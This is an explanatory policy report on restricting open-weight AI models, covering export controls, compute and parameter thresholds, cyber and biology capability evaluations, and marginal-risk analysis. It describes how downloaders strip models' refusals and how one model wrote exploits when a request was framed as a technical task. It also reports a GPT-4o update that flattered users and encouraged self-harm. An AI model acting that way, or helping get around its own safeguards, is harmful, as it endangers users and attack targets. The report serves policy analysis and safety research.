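# Restricting the release of open-weight AI models: export controls, licensing thresholds and their trade-offs

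## What open-weight models are and where a rule can act

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Since about 2023, governments have used, drafted or debated several kinds of restrictions on publishing such models. Each is limited by the fact that an open-weight model is a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it.

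A model's parameters, usually called weights, are the numbers it learns in training. A language model converts the text it receives into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and predicts the next piece of text. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the predictions are good. This is very expensive, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary*, a study of open-weight policy for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, that the weights hold the result of that spending. Someone who downloads them gets the result without paying for the training.

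### Closed, open-weight and open-source

The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, keeps the weights and lets users send requests to the model through an app or a programming interface. Developers release an open-weight model by publishing its weights.

"Open-source" is an older and stricter term than "open-weight". Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, traces it to the free software movement of the 1980s and 1990s, whose founders held that users had a right to run, study and modify a program, and to distribute the original and their own versions. The Open Source Initiative, which defines the term for software and now for AI, applies those freedoms to models and concludes that weights alone cannot provide them. Its standard also requires the training code and the training data or,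 where the law prevents sharing the data, a full description of it. Without these, an outsider can use and adapt a model but cannot rebuild it or find out how it acquired a particular bias.

A model's terms of use can also keep it from meeting the standard. One example is Kimi K3, a very large model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Under the terms on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, anyone can run, modify, fine-tune and sell copies of the model, but a business that hosts models for others and has revenue above $20 million over twelve months must first sign a separate agreement. Others have used the terms "open weight" and "open source" more loosely, but the programmer Simon Willison, in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), credits Moonshot AI with consistently calling the model "open weight".

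For most rules that governments have considered, the weights matter more than the rest of the package, because people who have the weights can use or repurpose a model without the data and code they would need to reproduce it.

A model whose weights can be downloaded only by applicants the developer approves is a borderline case. Whether it is open-weight depends on what approval involves. If the developer only verifies applicants' identities and then approves practically everyone, the model is still open-weight, because practically anyone can get the weights. The European Commission takes a similar approach to deciding which models count as open-source under the EU's AI Act. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission's guidelines require that anyone interested can obtain the model without payment or other restrictions, but allow user verification that does not unfairly discriminate.

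Suppose instead that the developer gives the weights only to fifty university laboratories. The model is not open-weight, because the public cannot download it, but it is not closed either, because the laboratories hold complete copies on computers that the developer does not run. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes gated access of this kind as a possible stage before full release, during which a developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans. Such access is awkward to write law about, because a rule triggered by transfer would cover the fifty laboratories but one triggered by publication would not. A single leak would also make the model open-weight in practice.

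Some developers let customers use a programming interface to fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further on their own data. This changes the model's behavior, but the model remains closed because customers never receive the weights.

### What the downloader gains and the developer loses

A downloader can do four things that matter for policy.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on private hardware, offline if necessary, where nobody else sees the requests. They can also fine-tune it with data and for a purpose they choose, which may include removing the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests. Or they can distill it, training a different model on its outputs. Users of closed models can attempt distillation too, but through an account that the developer can monitor and close.

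Finally, a downloader can pass the model on, altered or not. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts how, in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish models, investigated an intrusion into its own systems. Hugging Face used a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, that the American chipmaker Nvidia had compressed and republished. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning, merging, compression and distillation, often one after another, are standard practice among people who use open weights. The identifying marks that developers can embed in a model may not survive these changes, and current methods for working out a model's ancestry mostly neglect distillation. A regulator who finds a harmful model may therefore struggle to establish which release it came from.

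The developer of a closed model has usage logs on its own servers, can ask customers to identify themselves, and can look for signs of misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by an international group of experts, notes that such monitoring can help developers cut off malicious users, though some misuse is hard to detect and enforcement can get in the way of useful safety research. A developer that releases a model's weights can't monitor or cut off people who run private copies, because it has no logs of their use and no accounts to suspend.

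A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the power to recall it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If evaluators had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have forced them to.

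Releasing a model's weights is irrevocable regardless of anyone's policy, because a weights file works without contacting its developer. The developer therefore has no connection to cut and, as Hedlin (2026) puts it in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, no "kill switch". Deleting the official download makes the model harder for newcomers to find, but it does not affect copies that people already hold and can share. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of a released model as spreading "internationally and irreversibly".

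The developer's terms of use still apply after release, but they are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta, whose terms prohibited military uses of its open-weight models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes anyway. A developer in that position can complain or sue only if it learns of the breach and can reach the party responsible.

Released copies of an open-weight model can't be recalled, but many people who use these models never hold a copy. They pay a hosting company for access. On the day Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, Willison found seven providers already selling access to it through a single marketplace, OpenRouter. Each provider can keep logs and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. How many users need a host depends largely on the model's size.

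### Why size matters

To run quickly, a model's weights have to fit in the working memory of the machine. The amount needed is easy to estimate:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often store weights at 16 bits each. Compressing them to 8 or 4 bits, a process called quantization, saves memory at some cost in accuracy. The formula gives these figures for the weights alone:

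| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 31 billion | 62 GB | 31 GB | 15.5 GB |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

Real models come close to this. *Primers • Gemma 4* counts 8 billion parameters in the E4B version of Gemma 4, Google's family of open-weight models. Google says this version needs about 4.5 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, stored mostly at 4 bits, and Willison gives its download size as 1,560 gigabytes, somewhat above the 1,400 in the table.

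No laptop has that much working memory. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, Kimi K3 barely fits on one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, and needs at least sixteen B200 chips. The older H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them (1,128 gigabytes) are too few, but sixteen (2,256 gigabytes) are enough. One user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, confirms that two eight-chip servers can run the model. Serving many customers at once takes many more chips. The cloud company Northflank reports that Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more for commercial use.

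A popular design called mixture-of-experts reduces the arithmetic per word but not the memory a model needs. Such a model uses only a fraction of its weights for each piece of text. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, for example, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights, according to its model card. The next word may need different weights, so all of them have to stay loaded.

Quantization reduces the hardware needed to run a model, and downloaders can do it themselves. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* is a third party's version of the model with most of its weights compressed to 2.5 bits. By the formula, that comes to roughly 875 gigabytes, and it runs on a single server with eight H200 chips. Google warns that fine-tuning takes far more memory than running a model, although methods that adjust only a small set of added weights need much less.

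Users can run a small model without going through another company. To run the largest models, most people will have to rent servers or buy access from a host, and a rule can reach both kinds of company. But anyone can buy a hard drive that holds a terabyte and a half of weights, and keep the copy until the hardware to run it gets cheaper.

### Four control points

A rule can act on an open-weight model at four stages.

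During training, the developer is usually a single company with many chips, so it is comparatively easy to find. A rule at this stage can require the developer to notify a regulator or select its training data carefully. Casper and colleagues cite a method that filtered dangerous material out of the data using less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. The drawback of acting this early is that no one knows what the finished model will be able to do.

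Release comes next, and it is the last moment at which one party controls every copy. Evaluators can now test an actual model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends tests in which they deliberately retrain the model for harm to see how bad the worst case is. A prohibition is most effective at stopping a model from spreading at this stage, but a mistaken one also does the most harm, because it denies the model to every legitimate user at once.

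After release, a rule can still bind the companies that host or distribute models: websites that offer the weights for download, cloud companies that rent out servers, and providers that sell access. These companies are fewer and more visible than users, but they handle a great many models. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generating models on Hugging Face in 2025, and Casper and colleagues note that such platforms struggle to identify and remove models that violate their policies. Rules on these companies also do not reach copies that people exchange privately.

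The last point where a rule can act is the model's use. A government can punish a fraud or a cyberattack whatever tool the culprit used, and it can forbid its own agencies to run certain models. Rules on use burden legitimate developers least, but they act late, often after the harm is done. They also depend on someone noticing the misuse, which is harder when there are no logs.

### Four questions to ask of any rule

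Proposals to restrict open-weight models can sound alike but differ greatly in whom they cover, what triggers them, who decides, and what happens when someone breaks the rule.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains the duties that the EU's AI Act places on providers of the most capable models. A provider is a company that places a model on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based, and offering a download counts. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or learning that it will, so the rule can take effect during training. The Commission may accept a provider's argument that a model above the threshold is not among the most capable, and it may designate a model below the threshold. A provider that crosses the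 threshold may still release the model, but it must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties also apply to open-weight developers. The Commission has been able to impose fines for breaches since August 2, 2026.

Deciding whom a rule covers tends to be difficult because many people alter and republish models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. A firm that compresses a large model and publishes the result falls far below that threshold, as does someone who spends an afternoon removing the model's safeguards.

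Governments have used, drafted or debated four kinds of rule: export controls, mandatory approval before release, lighter duties such as testing and reporting, and restrictions on using or hosting foreign models. The United States first applied export controls to an AI model in June 2026, and China proposed them for large models that October. Most of the four kinds of rule need a threshold to determine which models they cover.

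## The case for restricting release, premise by premise

The most common argument for restricting open-weight releases is about misuse. Someone downloads a capable model, removes whatever makes it refuse, and uses it to break into computer systems or to work on a biological weapon. Getting from that worry to a rule against release takes five premises:

1. Some open-weight models give real help to people who want to do serious harm.
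2. Those people can remove the models' safeguards.
3. Nobody can undo a release.
4. The help exceeds what attackers already have.
5. A restriction would withhold the help for long enough to matter.

The case for restriction requires all five premises to hold for the same model and the same kind of harm. If a model adds a lot to what hackers can do but nothing to what is already available in biology, only the hacking risk could justify restricting it. The fifth premise depends on enforcement, especially on whether developers in other countries would release similar models anyway. The other four concern current models and attackers, and researchers have tested each to some degree.

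### Help with cyberattacks

The best evidence that open models can help with serious harm comes from cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured their hacking ability since 2023. In July 2026 it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first estimate of how far open models trail closed ones. For the paper, AISI tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

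AISI began with 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest 8 call for more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task. AISI then estimated each open model's lag by comparing its release date with those of closed models that had similar scores. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

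The researchers also ran the models on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, where an attacker has to chain 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates a human expert would need around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest closed models even then.

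From these results, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gives the network results less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

Other measurements of the lag are more recent or use different methods. The research organization Epoch AI combines many cyber tests into one index, which Barry uses in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* to estimate the lag of a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that estimate in *The Epoch Brief* in October. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart, compared general ability as well as hacking in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*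 (2026). It had earlier tested V4-Pro, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports the results. The most recent figures are from Raschka (2026), who counted the days that open models took to reach scores closed models had already achieved in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
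| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| The Decoder, citing CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |

The figures range from three to eight months, and the same model can get five or eight depending on the test. The difference between AISI's July estimate and Epoch's October one is not evidence of a trend, because the tests differ. The cyber figures need particular care because in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had recorded. AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would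 repeat them. Epoch's figure of six to seven months, counted back from late October, falls in March or April, so it is unclear whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with those jumps.

The first premise depends on what open models can do, not on how far they lag behind closed ones. If the best closed models were harmless, a model four months behind them would be harmless too. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives fairly concrete evidence for one such model. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a foothold. However, the simulated network has no defenders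 and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders deliberately left a path through it.

Kimi K3 was much weaker at building exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. The institutes gave it 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

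Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test a few months later in which an open model, GLM-5.3, built working exploits for six versions of a different browser, Firefox, at about $1,000 each. The model studied security patches that had not yet reached users and worked backward to the flaws they fixed. Firefox has over 200 million users, though the result covers only flaws that its makers had already found and fixed.

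Open models are also getting better at sustaining a long attack. The security company Irregular tests this with CyScenarioBench, on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models first solved some of it in early 2026. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Kimi K3 has now done so too, and it recovered from failed approaches more consistently than GLM-5.2.

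A low price makes a model more useful to attackers because they can afford more attempts. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one full-length run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The cheapest model also made the least progress, so these are not prices for the same result.

The first premise therefore holds for cyberattacks, at least against targets that are poorly defended or slow to install updates. These tests do not establish that an open model could get through a well-defended network.

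### Help with biological weapons

The evidence on biology is less direct. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Those results describe the best models AISI has tested, which have consistently been closed. Extending them to open models requires assuming that the general lag between open and closed models, which the report puts at four to eight months, also applies in biology.

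Under its safety policy, OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats (quoted in Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). As a precaution, OpenAI began treating its closed model ChatGPT Agent as High in July 2025. CAISI found GLM-5.2's general ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released five months after ChatGPT Agent. So if biological skill keeps pace with general skill, the leading open models have probably reached the level at which OpenAI started taking precautions.

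That condition may not hold. A developer may have removed biological material from the training data, and a model that answers written questions well may still be little use to someone with no laboratory experience. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on sensitive biology questions and found that it answered more of them, in more detail, than the US models it was compared with. But CAISI graded whether the answers were compliant and detailed, not whether they were correct, so the test is better evidence about GLM-5.2's safeguards than about its knowledge.

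### How long safeguards last

Removing an open model's safeguards is quick and easy, according to May 2026 research cited in Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). Most people who want an unrestricted model don't need to do this themselves, because others have already published modified versions. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, counts thousands of such versions of advanced open models on Hugging Face, including hundreds made from OpenAI's gpt-oss. Removing the safeguards also doesn't have to make a model less capable. When Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI removed the refusals from gpt-oss, it refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities.

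In cybersecurity, an attacker may not need to remove a model's safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to develop exploits when the request was presented as a technical task. Kimi K3's safeguards also did not prevent it from attempting attacks in the joint test. Security professionals make the same requests for legitimate reasons, so a developer who trained a model to refuse all such requests would lose those customers.

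Most safeguards designed to survive tampering adjust a model after it has learned the dangerous material, and a few hundred steps of further training, sometimes on harmless text, can undo them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to keep the model from learning the material.

They tried to filter out biological knowledge that was related to weapons but harmless in itself, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compiled a list of key terms from about 24,000 relevant papers and searched the training data for documents containing at least two of those terms. Their stricter filter discarded every such document, a little over 8% of the main training set. A milder version, applied in the last phase of training, passed flagged documents to a small model that restored the harmless ones. The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch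 on filtered or unfiltered data.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about the target knowledge and about as well on everything else. The team then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on the missing material for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The filtered models still resisted, and the team estimated that they withstood more than ten times as much tampering as the best earlier methods. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly broke the safeguard used for comparison but restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge.

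This is the best available reply to the claim that attackers can always recover what a developer has suppressed. If a model never learned something, an attacker has nothing to recover and must teach it from scratch. That takes good data, which may be the hardest part. The benchmark and documents that O'Brien's team used cost their makers over $200,000 to assemble, and they cover only the harmless stand-in.

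The reply has gaps, and O'Brien and colleagues found several of them. A filtered model answered well when they gave it a paper's abstract containing the answer, so a model connected to a search engine could look up much of what it had not learned, though they note that a person with the same search engine could too. Adding a second safeguard helped against this, but no combination of safeguards worked when they both retrained the model and gave it the answers. Their 10,000 training steps took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which is not much of an obstacle for a determined group. Their models were also small, performed well below other open models of the same size, and were tested mostly with multiple-choice questions.

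OpenAI's results with gpt-oss are less encouraging. The company filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the biology content of several training datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, and found no real difference in biology. Halving the biology content is a much weaker intervention than removing it, since a model can learn a fact from the half that remains. Neither study involved filtering the training data for a model anywhere near the size of Kimi K3.

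Filtering also looks better suited to biology than to hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents and fails for general tendencies such as toxic language. Hacking seems to depend heavily on general skill at programming and at working through long tasks. Wallace and colleagues found that most of gpt-oss's failures on their hacking tests were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. A developer can't filter out general abilities like persistence without ruining the product. So filtering might eventually make the second premise false for biological weapons while leaving it true for cyberattacks.

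### What irreversibility adds

The third premise is the least disputed, since developers can't recall copies that people already hold. Even Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), who are skeptical of much research on the dangers of open models, accept it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*.

Irreversibility makes a mistaken release harder to correct than a mistaken delay, but it does not make a release harmful in itself. A weak model from 2023 will be available forever, and almost nobody objects to that. A developer that waits three months and finds no danger can still publish, three months late. If it publishes first and the danger turns up three months later, it has no equivalent remedy. This is a reason to test before release, and a stronger one when the tests are more uncertain.

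The danger from a released model can also change after release, even though its weights stay the same. People may find better tools to connect it to or better data to train it on, which makes it more useful to attackers. Meanwhile, defenders fix the flaws it can find. Which effect is larger will vary by model, and a test on the day of release can't predict it.

### Help compared with what?

Everything so far could be true of a model whose release made no difference because attackers already had something as good. The difference a release makes is usually called marginal risk. The standard definition in this debate comes from Kapoor and colleagues, who define it as the extent to which open models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond what closed models or existing technologies such as web search already make possible. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024),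 the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists the six steps of their method. An analyst specifies the threat, assesses the existing risk without open models, assesses existing defenses, presents evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add, assesses how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

The Firefox test illustrates these steps. The threat is that a criminal attacks people in the days before a security patch reaches them. Skilled people could already work backward from a patch to a flaw, so some risk exists without open models. Automatic updates are an existing defense. GLM-5.3 adds an option priced at about $1,000, which matters only in comparison with what the criminal would otherwise pay a person or a closed model. Epoch's headline result, though striking, does not include that comparison, so the fourth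 step is incomplete. Browser makers could respond by getting patches to users faster. The main uncertainty is how a controlled test carries over to attacks on real people.

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues surveyed research on seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, scams and disinformation. They found that most of the studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. They said the evidence was weak and would change as models and defenses did, but they did not say the risk was low.

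The most thorough attempt to measure marginal risk before a release is OpenAI's 2025 work on gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues tested how dangerous the model could become if an attacker trained it further. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and several million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They then used OpenAI's best training methods to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology and hacking, and compared the results with other models.

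The extra training helped in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it learned to search the web better. The model beat human experts on long written questions about biological threats but remained worse than them at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below High, on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and one point above it on the fourth. On tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 overall and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1, an open model, with web search.

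The comparison with existing open models mattered most for the fourth premise. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, though often by a small margin. It was about equal to Kimi K2 on one test, slightly ahead of DeepSeek's model on another, and indistinguishable from all three competitors on a third. It was clearly better only on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, on most of the biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched the version OpenAI planned to release.

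The extra training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking ability. Wallace's team trained it on 264 security puzzles, and it still scored below o3 on every test. All the models failed completely on the simulated networks unless they received hints. An attacker could make up for some weakness by trying repeatedly, but the team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional-level ones. That may be practical for someone privately searching public code for vulnerabilities, but it would attract attention against a live system.

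OpenAI concluded that the added risk was small and released gpt-oss. If anything, its comparison with rival open models overstated the added risk, because the team did not give those models the same hostile training and so underestimated their capabilities. The team also admits that its training data were limited and that several tests were too noisy to separate close competitors. Özcan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision with no outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks and published no comparable tests.

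The findings of OpenAI's study quickly became outdated, though its method has held up better. In August 2025, no model in the study could get through a simulated network unaided. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 got through a different simulated network in one of ten runs.

How much Kimi K3 added also depends on the baseline. It added a good deal compared with other open models, getting six steps further than GLM-5.2 on the simulated network, but nothing in raw ability compared with the best closed models, which were far ahead. The second comparison is only reassuring if attackers can use those closed models for attacks despite the monitoring and the risk of losing their accounts. To the extent that they can't, other open models are the better baseline. AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as preparation time because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws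 before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

A test that looks only at marginal risk also allows small increases to accumulate. Suppose a release is acceptable whenever it scores no more than four points above the best existing open model. After ten releases, open models could score 40 points higher, and every one of them would have passed. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, which requires some fixed threshold of capability. The problem is worse when many developers release models, because each can use the others' models as its baseline. All three open models that OpenAI used for comparison were Chinese.

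### The attacks of 2026

If open models give attackers new capabilities, the effect should eventually show up in attacks. Until the autumn of 2026, there was little sign of this. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

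That changed within weeks. On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using automated hacking frameworks, programs that direct an AI model through an attack. Security professionals had designed them to test their clients' defenses. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in an October intrusion at the European Commission, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

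The NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to these frameworks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." The resellers sell access to closed models without the developers' permission. The agency therefore treated open models and resold access as interchangeable, and its statement doesn't specify what share of the attacks used each.

This makes it hard to attribute the rise to open weights. An attacker who lost access to open models could turn to a reseller, and the frameworks would work with either. Showing that open models were responsible would require finding attacks that would not have happened, or would have been rarer or less damaging, if attackers had only had resold access. Resold access is not a perfect substitute, though, because a closed developer can find resold accounts and shut them down, which makes them less reliable than a downloaded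 copy and probably more expensive.

The available records also likely understate the role of open models, because developers have no logs of how private copies are used and so can't report their misuse. A victim who finds traces of a framework may be unable to tell which model was involved. A shortage of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that open models are rarely involved.

The NCSC also said that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, that their tools gave them no capability beyond what a typical attacker already had, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. There is still some marginal risk, as Kapoor and colleagues define it, because a familiar attack that becomes faster, cheaper and more persistent can do more harm in total. But the NCSC's findings mean that much of the added harm falls on organizations that have neglected basic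 precautions, and that they could avoid it without any rule on models. A restriction on release would close only one of the attackers' two sources, and only for future models, since attackers already have GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

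## Thresholds: deciding which models a rule covers

A government that wants to keep the next Kimi K3 off the internet, but has no quarrel with small models such as Gemma 4 E4B, has to draw a line between them. Lawmakers have used or drafted four kinds of line, or threshold:

- training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model
- parameter count, the number of weights in the finished model
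- measured capability, the model's results on tests of something dangerous, such as carrying out a cyberattack
- relative position, meaning how the model compares with others, for instance with the best model already public

Capability tests are meant to measure danger directly. Compute and parameter counts are used as proxies for danger because developers can calculate them easily. A threshold based on how a model compares with others comes closer to measuring what its release would add.

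The table compares the thresholds in five rules. China's draft export controls would cover a model that meets any one of the three conditions, according to the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026).

| Rule | Training compute | Parameters | Capability or relative position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 (presumption only) | One factor if the Commission designates a model | Matches or exceeds the most advanced models |
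| US export rule of January 2025 (abandoned that May) | More than 10^26 | None | Exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26, including later fine-tuning | None | None |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10^26 | None | None |
| China's draft of October 2026 | 10^26 or more | 2 trillion or more | Among the top ten in the world |

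The EU AI Act's test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and its threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute is a proxy for that. California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This criterion suits open-weight models poorly because a company can give away a powerful model and earn little from it. The US rule did not apply to published weights, and China's draft excludes technology that is already public, so an open-weight model can exceed every threshold in either and remain uncontrolled.

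### Counting operations and parameters

A short formula gives a good estimate of the compute in a language model's main phase of training:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D the number of tokens in the training data. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition for each parameter used. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

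DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

DeepSeek V3's training compute was a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the 10^26 in the American and Chinese rules. Five months before V3, Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. By the same formula, its training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, more than eleven times as many as V3's. DeepSeek's own tests put V3 ahead of Llama on most benchmarks, so the EU's compute threshold, applied alone, covers the weaker model but not the stronger one.

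An outsider can check such a figure against the hardware. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Each chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so the total is at most about 10^25 operations. The formula gives a third of that, which is plausible because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, which doubles the chips' speed and raises the maximum to 2 × 10^25. An inspector who knew only the chip-hours could not have been certain whether the model exceeded the EU's threshold.

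Mixture-of-experts models can exceed a parameter threshold while staying below a compute threshold, because their training compute depends only on the parameters active for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses about one in eighteen of them per token. Training it would have taken 6 × 10^25 operations if it had used them all. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, well over the 2 trillion in China's draft. Because only 104 billion are active, it would reach 10^26 operations only after training on about 160 trillion tokens, nearly eleven times V3's training data. A model of the same size that used every parameter would get there after 6 trillion. A model can also exceed the compute threshold while staying below the parameter threshold. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters, all active, on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but the model would have only half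 the parameters that China's draft specifies.

The advantage of using parameter count for open-weight models is that anyone who downloads the file can check it. The file doesn't show how much compute was used in training, so a regulator has to rely on the developer's word or on estimates like those above. But a parameter threshold is easy to stay under. 荣 lists three Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters (Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0), while DeepSeek-V4-Pro is below that size, at 1.6 trillion, despite ranking among the world's best.

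Size is still a rough guide to capability. Özcan and colleagues noted in July 2025 that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times larger than others. They treat size as an imperfect proxy for capability, but think differences that large are a good reason not to put all open-weight models under one rule.

### Why a fixed compute line goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put the gain at about sixfold a year. If a capability takes C₀ operations today, then after t years it takes:

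C(t) = C₀ ÷ 6^t

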